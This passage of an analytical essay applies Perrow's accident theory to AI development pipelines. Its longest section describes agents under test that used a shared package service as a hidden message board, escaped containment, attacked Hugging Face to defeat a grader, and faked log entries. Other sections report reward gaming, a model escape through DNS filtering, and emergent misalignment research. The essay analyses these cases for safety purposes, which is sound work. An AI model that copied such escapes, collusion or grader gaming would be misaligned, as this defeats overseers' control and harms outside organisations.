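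Language models can make indirect information worse by writing a convincing explanation of an error. In one of Wu's incidents, a malformed character cut short a request to a model, and the resulting error messages ended up in a store of notes that another model was supposed to summarise. That model wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant sent it to the user in a regular digest. An engineer could prevent a repeat largely by sending error messages to a different output.

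A person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70 per cent of the silent failures. This suggests that people should keep reading some of the output in a pipeline where agents summarise one another's work. It does not show that the system's 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, were useless, because Wu counted only failures that the tests had missed.

### Limited understanding

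Perrow distinguished between industries that assemble things and industries that transform raw material, such as chemical manufacturing. In a transformation process, people often know what works without knowing why, and small faults can spread in surprising ways. AI training is a transformation process. Engineers can inspect every weight in a model, but they can't tell from the weights how the model will behave.

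The clearest example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour far beyond that task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave hostile or harmful answers about 20 per cent of the time. Training did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. The code was the same in both cases, so an engineer who checked only the code would not have predicted the difference.

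Later experiments confirm the effect, but their results differ on how general it is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Both may be right, since an effect can appear in many kinds of model without appearing every time the training is repeated. If larger models are more vulnerable, as the second study suggests, commercial developers have more reason to worry than the figure of 2 in 12 implies.

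*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong et al., 2026) reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training examples. Earlier researchers had reported rapid recovery after a little corrective training, but most of that recovery disappeared when the paper controlled for answer length. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff et al., 2026) describes the bad behaviour as broad but uneven, so a short list of test questions could easily miss it.

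Researchers have not agreed on a cause. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that separately trained models show similar internal changes, which suggests a common mechanism. But supporters of different explanations have used different models and data, so nobody can yet compare the explanations fairly.

Developers can reduce the problem without fully understanding it. The models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept more than 90 per cent of the performance on the task. Checkpoints are therefore valuable if someone tests them for more than the intended skill. However, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that stopping early removed the effect in one model and only hid it in another. It also cites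 evidence that some other remedies make misalignment rarer but allow it to reappear in particular contexts.

### The case for calling the pipeline linear

The main stages run in a known order, so an engineer can often trace how bad data would reach a customer. But most of the interactions described above either linked stages outside that order or occurred within one stage. OpenAI's reward signals acted on the same model at the same time, and Anthropic's workaround affected a bug that its engineers did not know about.

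Developers can also test parts separately, which catches many ordinary component failures. Testing works less well for combinations of parts, because there are too many to test them all. Wu found that the parts involved in the assistant's failures were usually simple and correct, and that the problems arose where the parts connected. Wu reviewed the automated checks for 15 incidents. The checks already in place could not have fully prevented any of them, but checks added afterwards would have blocked repeats of 13.

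Those figures support both sides. The checks did not cover new failures, as Perrow would expect, but the operator learned from most of them. AI developers can do this too. Subliminal learning and emergent misalignment surprised researchers at first, but a developer who trains on model-written data can now test for both, so either failure would be harder to call unanticipated.

The strongest argument for the linear view is that software keeps records and lets people repeat events. An AI engineer can often restore a checkpoint, change one setting and compare the results, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island could not rerun the accident with one valve open. Anthropic's engineers reduced their compiler problem to a small program that reproduced it, and the experiments on subliminal learning depend on student models that differ only in their teacher's data.

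Records help only if they capture the relevant facts and people can interpret them. In Wu's longest incident, backups to an external disk failed for 60 days. The operating system blocked both the backups and the diagnostic tools, so the tools returned nothing, and the assistant recorded this as normal. Even a complete log of a training run would show how each weight changed but not what the model had learned, and repeating the largest runs to find out would cost too much.

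The evidence from companies also predates much of the automation, since the failures at Anthropic and OpenAI happened in 2025. Agents may add interactions by changing more shared software, or remove some by testing combinations that people never had time to test.

### Stage by stage

Perrow's signs are unevenly spread along the pipeline, so a single place on his chart would be misleading.

| Stage | Interactions | Main reason |
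|---|---|---|
| Gathering and filtering data | Mostly linear | Documents pass through known filters in order, but model-written data can carry traits the filters miss |
| Pretraining | Mostly linear | One task and one main measure of error guide the run, though people understand little of what the model learns |
| Reinforcement learning | Complex | Several rewards act on one model, its own attempts affect its training, and narrow lessons can spread |
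| Evaluation | Mixed | The tests have a clear order, but they give indirect information and can miss behaviour that appears only in certain contexts |
| Release and serving | Mixed | Hardware, routing and compilers can interact unexpectedly, but engineers can usually trace and reverse changes |
| Monitoring and reuse of output | Complex where models check or train one another | Models may share blind spots, and their output can return to training |

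Reinforcement learning is the strongest candidate for the complex side of Perrow's chart. It shows nearly all of his signs of complexity, and experiments and a commercial failure support placing it there. Pretraining is closer to his example of drug manufacture, which is difficult but mostly linear. Pretraining would become more complex if agents could change the data, the training code and the tests during the same run, because a better score might then come from any of the three.

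## How much slack is there between the stages?

If people can stop a training run and think whenever something looks odd, reinforcement learning belongs nearer to the university than to the nuclear plant on Perrow's chart, however complex it is.

### Perrow's signs of tight coupling

Perrow judged coupling by what a process lets people do when something goes wrong. These are his main signs that a system is tightly coupled:

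- The process can't wait. A chemical reaction carries on while the operators discuss it.
- The steps have to follow a fixed order.
- Only one method reaches the goal, so people can't switch to another.
- The organisation has few spare materials, machines or staff.
- Buffers and substitutes exist only where the designers put them in beforehand. In a loosely coupled system, people can often improvise them.

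Data collection shows few signs of tight coupling. Stored documents don't degrade, engineers can rerun a faulty filter, and they can usually replace a bad source. Pretraining has to come after data collection and before most of the reinforcement learning, so the order is largely fixed. But engineers can stop a pretraining run at a checkpoint and resume it a week later. The delay may leave thousands of expensive chips idle, but it doesn't damage the model.

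Reinforcement learning can stop in the same way. But while it runs, each round of attempts, scores and adjustments directly follows the last, and the only buffers are those engineers have built, such as a monitor or a limit on what a container can reach. Evaluation has more slack because staff can repeat a test or call in outside experts, if managers are willing to delay the release.

Serving a released model leaves less slack, because customers' requests arrive continuously and a company that has to withdraw a model needs an older one ready to replace it. Monitoring leaves the least slack when the monitor has to check each action before it takes effect. Months can pass before anyone trains on the records from users and monitors, so the link from the last stage back to the first is loose unless a developer automates it.

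### Stopping a run and noticing a fault

The pipeline has two kinds of coupling. Physical coupling concerns what happens when people stop the process, and it is weak in most of the pipeline because halting a run does no damage. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an example from February 2026. The company noticed that a model in training, Claude Mythos Preview, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model also kept adding disclaimers to win a reward intended for honesty. Staff went back three days to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the training tasks and resumed training.

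Coupling in time depends on how fast work moves from stage to stage compared with how fast people notice a fault. Automation tends to tighten this coupling. Bianchi and colleagues point out that a model that has the same error rate as a person but works faster makes more errors in the same time. But automation can also give people time. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue that pressure to fight at machine speed could make a military crisis escalate by accident, but that well-used automation in nuclear operations could process information faster and give leaders more time to decide.

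As a hypothetical example of coupling in time, suppose the stages of a pipeline hand over finished work every 6 hours and a fault takes 36 hours to detect. The fault can pass through six hand-overs before anyone knows about it. By then, a model may have been trained on a bad batch of data and may have written tasks for training another model. If each batch instead waits 48 hours at a hold point, staff find the fault 12 hours before the first hand-over, and it doesn't reach the next stage.

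If a fault takes time *D* to detect and hand-overs are *H* apart, the fault passes about *D*/*H* hand-overs, rounded down. The stages are tightly coupled in time when this ratio is well above one and loosely coupled when it is below one. A developer can lower the ratio by slowing the hand-overs or finding faults sooner. In the example, a test that found the fault within five hours would protect the later stages as well as the hold point does, without the delay.

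The formula assumes that every batch waits for the full period. If the stages instead exchanged work every 48 hours, a fault that arose an hour before an exchange would still get through. Waiting helps only if something can reveal the fault in the meantime. Users' complaints were the clearest sign of the 2025 faults on Anthropic's servers, but a model waiting at a hold point has no users to report problems.

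Detection times in real laboratories vary widely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of alerting staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system detects worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The two periods add up to about an hour, which is short compared with most hand-overs between stages, though an agent can take many actions in that time.

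But that time is counted only from when the monitor detects something. Anthropic investigated because OpenAI had disclosed an incident of its own, and found that its models had entered real computer systems during security tests. For most evaluations, Anthropic had been checking only a sample of transcripts, after the tests were over. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and the safety group Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. If a monitor never detects a fault, *D* may be months, and even a week's hold would not be enough.

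### What a rollback cannot undo

Restoring a checkpoint repairs a model but doesn't undo what the model has already done. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025 because the model ran on the company's own servers, but it couldn't take back the advice people had already received. A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download can't withdraw them. When OpenAI delayed an open model to run more safety tests, its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Samaa TV, *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*).

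Agents can also change systems outside the company. By late October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI can restore an earlier copy of its model, but each of those organisations has to check and repair its own systems.

Training data is hard to withdraw once models have trained on it. If a faulty model has written data for other models, restoring the faulty model doesn't fix the others. Staff have to find every model that trained on the data, which requires good records of which model wrote what, and return each one to a checkpoint from before that training. Deleting the obviously bad examples may not be enough, because in experiments on subliminal learning, traits passed through data that looked harmless. Three days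 of lost work on one model could become weeks of lost work on several.

### An outage that spread every five minutes

Cloudflare (2025), whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, published a detailed account of its outage on 18 November 2025. The outage began with a file for a machine-learning system and spread through automatic hand-overs like those in the example, though it did not involve AI agents or the training of a large model.

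Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits it should consider. Bots change their tactics quickly, so a program rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to every machine on the network. On the day of the outage, engineers changed some permissions on the database behind the file. The program's query did not specify which database to search, so it now returned duplicate entries. The file normally listed about 60 traits, and the software had room for 200. The duplicates pushed the new file past that limit, and the software crashed.

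| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' traffic shows the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two services around the failing software, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | They are confident that the file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the program from making and sending new files |
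| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network and most traffic recovers |
| 17:06 | All services work normally |

The first alarm came three minutes after the first errors, which is less than one refresh interval. But the engineers took another 173 minutes to stop the file from going out, and the program could send out about 35 versions between the first errors and the stop. To be useful, *D* therefore has to include the time people take to work out what to stop, unless they can safely stop everything at once.

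The speed of the refresh also made the fault harder to diagnose. The permissions had changed on only part of the database, so each new file might be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's public status page, which ran on another company's equipment, then went down by coincidence, and some engineers took that as further evidence of an attacker.

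On an older version of the software, the same file caused no crash, but the model gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people. In an AI pipeline, this kind of fault would be more dangerous than a crash, because work would continue and the next stage would receive plausible but wrong numbers.

Cloudflare could restore a known good file in minutes once it had diagnosed the problem, so physical coupling was weak. But people who had been locked out then all tried to log in to Cloudflare's control panel at once, and the backlog slowed the panel down again for most of an hour.

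### More code for each reviewer

Spare staff are another form of slack, and agents that write code quickly can use it up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, from 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. The data run from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within a year by using AI.

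The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39 to 21 per cent.

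He and colleagues found little sign that this let more bad code through, though that would be the expected result. Developers merged 85 per cent of pull requests into the company's code, down slightly from 91 per cent. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change also fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository.

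The merge rate is weak evidence either way, since lenient reviewers approve both good and bad code. Reversals are better evidence, but they reveal only faults someone has noticed. If overloaded reviewers take longer to notice faults, the reversals will come later or not at all. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but leave open whether the code now contains more hidden defects or has become harder to maintain. The company was unusually keen on AI, so its experience may not be typical.

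Review queues can provide some slack. AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer than others to get from the first human review to merging, after the researchers allowed for size, author and month. The delay gave people more time to spot a mistake, though nobody had planned it for that purpose. Late in the study, the company began to approve some changes automatically, which removed both the delay and the human review for those changes.

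*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests a quarter. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no trace of AI, the same share as before coding agents came into use. The review rate for AI-written changes typically differed from this by 8 percentage points, but the difference disappeared when the analysis gave more equal weight to each contributor. However, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change, which suggests people were reading less closely.

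The shortage can affect training as well as code. Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with their supporting software and graders) faster than it could vet them. Automated tools flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to check each flag, and flaws began to arrive faster than staff could filter or fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

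In April Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged problems, from broken tasks to graders that a model could cheat, in more than 10 per cent of the environments then in use. This is the most direct evidence that a laboratory had come to pass work between stages faster than it could check it. The evidence comes from Anthropic itself, which also credits the clean-up with preventing worse behaviour in its models.

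### The pauses of 2026

The April freeze was the first of four major stops that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026.

| Stop | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | New environments outran the checks on them | Changes to reinforcement-learning environments | About a month | Testing and repair of existing environments |
| OpenAI, July and August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | Smaller training runs, other research and work on products |
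| Anthropic, summer | Claude models had entered real systems during security tests | Outside security tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training, with some environments still on hold at the end of August | Lower-risk training and product releases |
| OpenAI, September | A research model had reached the internet from a restricted environment | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Attempts by teams of agents to break the company's containment |

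These stops support the claim that physical coupling is weak, since both companies halted important work for days or weeks and then resumed most of it. They are weaker evidence of slack between the stages, because three of the four began only after models had reached systems outside their test or training environments. By then, the fault had already passed the point where slack would have helped most.

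OpenAI's first stop began on 20 July, when it shut down the container service it used for training. It brought back a more restricted version, then decided separately for each kind of work whether it was safe to resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned runs were still on hold in mid-August while smaller ones continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the large run restarted on 28 August under new security rules, while some small experimental runs were still waiting. It also says that the company had delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, its next model.

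OpenAI says that the new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", without giving a sum. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Its training figures suggest that the measures had little effect on the total computing power allocated to reinforcement learning. On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra further because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that in the following week the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent and made up about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of this computing power, and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent.

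This fits Perrow's signs of loose coupling, because the company could use its chips for other work. Managers may be more willing to order a pause that leaves few chips idle, because it costs less. But such a pause protects less than it seems to if the fault lies in something that all the models share. Moving work from Astra to another model would not help if both ran in containers with the same weakness, so shutting down the whole container service in July was a more thorough stop.

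Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September. An online commentary, *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, judged that neither company had come close to a full pause and that halting higher-risk training probably hurt Anthropic much more than halting security tests. Anthropic released a new model, Fable 5.1, around then, but the commentary points out that its training had probably finished long before. A release during a pause is therefore poor evidence that the pause was a sham, because lost training time would affect only later models.

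OpenAI's training pause in September raised doubts about whether people can always halt a run. A research model escaped through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch also failed. A checkpoint is little use if operators can't stop the agent causing the damage. OpenAI improved its shutdown systems before it resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune.

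OpenAI also used the 11 days to look for other gaps. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how teams of agents tried to escape from new offline training environments. The agents found unknown flaws that let them leave their containers, move between systems and reach the internet, as well as ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. A short pause was therefore enough to find serious faults, including some the company had missed during its security work in the summer.

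Delay can hold back repairs as well as faults. One of the flaws OpenAI found, in the common data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own programs on other people's computers. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous. They did not release a new version at the time, so people using the published one still had the flaw.

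## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 under the three views

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies and an outside group have published accounts of the incident, which makes it a better test of the three views than most.

### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the company wanted to measure the most its models could do so that it could decide what safeguards they needed. OpenAI therefore switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It also let some agents reason for far longer than its commercial products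 allow.

About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

Each agent worked in its own container without direct access to the internet. But many tasks required extra software, so OpenAI let the agents download packages from an internal service called Artifactory. Many jobs used the same copy of this service and the same login, so agents that were meant to be isolated could see traces of one another's work there.

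Some of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers had not intended this, but it can be hard to tell whether a particular flaw is exploitable. They estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22 per cent. The second figure may be lower than the first because an agent can sometimes get the flag by another route. Those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

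### Two months of warnings

Agents had been misusing Artifactory since the spring. Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI staff, speaking at a security conference, traced the breach to 7 May. The technical report's account begins on 8 May, with a training task that depended on files the agent couldn't reach. On 12 May an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file, and others soon began leaving notes too. By 26 May agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access.

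On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to the evaluation and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop.

Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the service and it went down. Staff who investigated the outage found the administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, reported the flaw to the software's maker and built a new copy without the shared login. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about it or understand its importance. The tests resumed on 7 July.

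### The attack and its discovery

Within hours some of the new agents got past their isolation and reached the internet, and from there agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and that roughly 1,200 of them used a new message board in Artifactory to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack, which began on 11 July, less than three days after the board appeared.

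The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and saw a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events but no evidence that the agents tampered with the public models and datasets.

Hugging Face later concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, according to a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). METR agrees, but thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked rather than steal answers. They had already worked out the flags but believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to defeat this check, which OpenAI was not using, when they could have cheated without leaving the test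 environment.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which its AI-assisted monitoring flagged. It cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. Its staff had first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The staff then switched to an open model on their own machines.

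OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, in a largely separate episode, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's own systems. The files the staff recovered included Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same agents. OpenAI shut down the evaluation and later paused some of its training.

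By then the attack had been over for a week. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents had stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR ranked as the main coordinators. METR suspects some outside process ended them, but does not know which. Luck may therefore have limited the damage as much as Hugging Face's response did.

### What the investigators could not establish

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Most of their roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for a person to read in that time, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The same model had run about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.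 Hugging Face and OpenAI also used AI to study their records, so people have directly checked only a small part of the evidence behind any of the three accounts.

Some of the records are also false. At least 96 transcripts contained entries that agents had faked while looking for ways to fool the grader. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but it might have missed better ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two refer to different records.

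OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the final week. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether better safeguards would have worked, or how well OpenAI had responded. It also had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, so it could not rerun the attack with one condition changed.

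### The case for a normal accident

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" involving impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. This is close to Perrow's definition of a system accident. Each condition was tolerable alone. An impossible task wastes computing time, a persistent model is useful, and a shared package service is ordinary software infrastructure. The conditions combined in Artifactory, the shared package service, where an agent stuck on an impossible task could find hundreds of others looking for a way to cheat.

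Training added another connection, because the model itself carried a fault from the training environment into the evaluation, a route that nobody had planned. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents had an unplanned message board and internet access. Some training tasks rewarded agents for probing the systems around them, and OpenAI's later review found that this behaviour had increased during one of the runs. Staff erased the old messages when they rebuilt Artifactory on 6 July, but the model retained what it had learned.

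The evaluation should have been loosely coupled, since the agents were supposed to work separately and staff could stop them without damaging anything. The message board tightened the coupling by shortening the time between one agent's discovery and the others' response. On 11 July, after one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent within the day. The alert that led OpenAI to the incident came eleven days after the agents' first internet access following the rebuild.

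This reading also suits OpenAI, because a company looks less careless if nobody could have foreseen the accident. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* also applies Perrow's label but does not examine what OpenAI's staff already knew when they restarted the tests.

### The case for a missed signal

A high-reliability organisation would have stopped work after the alert of 27 June until someone understood it, as the crew of the Carl Vinson stopped work over a lost tool. The on-call staff may have dismissed the alert because signs of hacking are easy to explain away during a hacking test. But the agents were attacking the equipment around the test instead of the software they had been assigned.

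Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois, made a similar criticism in Ramesh's article *When the sandbox won't hold* (2026). He thinks OpenAI should have reassessed the risk each time the agents gained a new capability, rather than relying on an assessment made at the start of the test. Stopping the evaluation would also have been safe and would have sacrificed fairly little. A rule that let any employee stop the test, like the one on an aircraft carrier's flight deck, would have suited this case well.

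OpenAI has conceded part of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, overstates this, since an earlier response might still have been the wrong one.

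The alert of 27 June may have resembled many harmless ones. The discovery of 5 July is stronger evidence, because nobody needs hindsight to see that agents with administrator control of a shared service are a serious problem. OpenAI's staff acted on that discovery, but they apparently treated it as a flaw in Artifactory and did not ask why their agents kept trying to break into it. The people who had seen the message board could have helped answer that question if their knowledge had reached the leaders managing the response.

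### The case for a preventable failure

In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, says the environment was never truly sealed because the agents could connect to a package service. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect high-risk systems from the internet. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the attackers' speed and autonomy as new but draws familiar lessons about isolating whatever runs code, giving each account as little access as possible, and watching the accounts that machines use. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, adds that companies routinely monitor network traffic in and out of such containers.

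Monitoring is the strongest part of this case. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform but ran evaluations on a separate system without monitoring by default. OpenAI therefore had a suitable precaution but had not extended it to one of the places that most needed it. The company estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

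That estimate comes from OpenAI, which expanded the monitoring after the incident and knew what it had missed. METR did not check it. An alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the June alert had not stopped the test.

The case is weaker for isolation. The agents used previously unknown flaws, and the same employee said that the company could not patch everything "a creative AI can do". Zack Korman, whose company sells oversight of AI agents, reasonably argued to Booth that developers should be confident that models can't escape but should still monitor them in case that confidence is wrong.

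OpenAI also reports preliminary experiments on a simpler precaution, giving models the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use. This reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. If that result holds, changing one condition might have prevented most of the dangerous behaviour, even if the accident depended on several.

### Sorting the facts

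| Fact | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI switched off its hacking filters | Management decision | The company did this deliberately, to measure the models' full ability |
| Some tasks were impossible | Component failure | The test items were faulty |
| Artifactory had unknown security flaws | Component failure | The software did not enforce its own access rules |
| Many jobs shared one service and one login | Management decision | Staff chose a convenient design that linked the agents |
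| Agents began to exchange messages in May | Unanticipated interaction | Nobody had designed or expected this use of the service |
| Habits from training reappeared in the test | Unanticipated interaction | Developers knew that models exploit graders, but apparently did not expect this result |
| The test continued after 27 June | Management decision | Staff knew about the activity and let it go on |
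| The tests resumed on 7 July without monitoring of the agents' reasoning | Management decision | Staff had just found a serious break-in |
| Agents set up a new message board on 8 July | Component failure | Isolation failed in a way that staff had already seen |
| Agents found weaknesses at Hugging Face | Component failure | The faults were ordinary ones, in another organisation |

The message board appears twice, in different classes, because staff had learned about it in between. If the agents had carried out the same attack in May, it would have been a good candidate for a system accident. But by July, people at OpenAI had seen the messages, the internet access and the break-in at Artifactory. The attack on Hugging Face was therefore not a system accident by the standard that led Perrow to exclude Challenger. His theory explains well how the danger arose, but the decisions of late June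 and early July better explain why it remained when the attack began.

### Parts that look for connections

Perrow did not anticipate components like these agents when he developed his theory. A stuck valve does not search for other faults, so an accident at a nuclear plant requires several faults to coincide. An agent tries one action after another until something brings it closer to a result like those its training rewarded. It pursues a goal in that limited sense, whether or not it has feelings about it. Haldar rightly objects to commentary that describes the agents as "giddy with excitement". Justin Cappos, a computer scientist quoted in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*, expects models to pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless developers train them not to.

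When many agents search for a way out of their containers, a rare combination of faults is much more likely to matter. Suppose that each agent has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping. If 10,000 agents search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent. Even if each agent's chance is only one in 10,000, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. The chances for each agent are invented, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and one that succeeded could tell the others how.

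METR found that some agents also ran experiments likely to ruin their own scores because the results would help the group. Others recruited agents that had little time left and pressed them to volunteer. Testing one agent at a time would probably not have revealed this behaviour, because it depended on the presence of other agents.

Perrow's phrase "interaction of failures" still has some merit here. He counted operators as components even though they have goals and improvise. The crew at Three Mile Island, for example, cut back the water because they were trying to protect the plant. The agents' habit of breaking rules can also be counted as a training failure that combined with the failures in Artifactory and the benchmark.

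The phrase "interaction of failures" describes how the openings arose better than it describes how the agents found and used them. It suggests that the failures combined by chance, and here they mostly did not. The impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for flaws in Artifactory, while ordinary users might have gone for years without finding them.

This makes it harder for a developer to call such an accident unanticipated. Once a company knows that its agents search for ways around obstacles, it can assume that they will eventually use any connection it leaves open, as security engineers already assume about human attackers. It doesn't have to predict which connection they will find. But Perrow's pessimism also has some support, because more capable agents search better and every shared service gives them more to search. OpenAI's staff blocked the routes they knew about on 5 and 6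 July, but agents had found another by 8 July.

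## Do AI developers meet the conditions for high reliability?

OpenAI's decisions before the attack on Hugging Face fell well short of what an aircraft carrier's crew would have done. But the carriers' safety record depended on habits and conditions that took decades to build, so it is fairer to ask whether AI developers have those conditions or are acquiring them. Their record in 2026 is mixed. Developers now share some lessons quickly after a public failure, but they are poor at noticing small failures beforehand. Their models and safety teams also change too fast for experience to build up. Outsiders can see more of the developers' work than a year ago but have little power to change it.

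### Learning from small failures

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR collected small failures from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. The main finding, as summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

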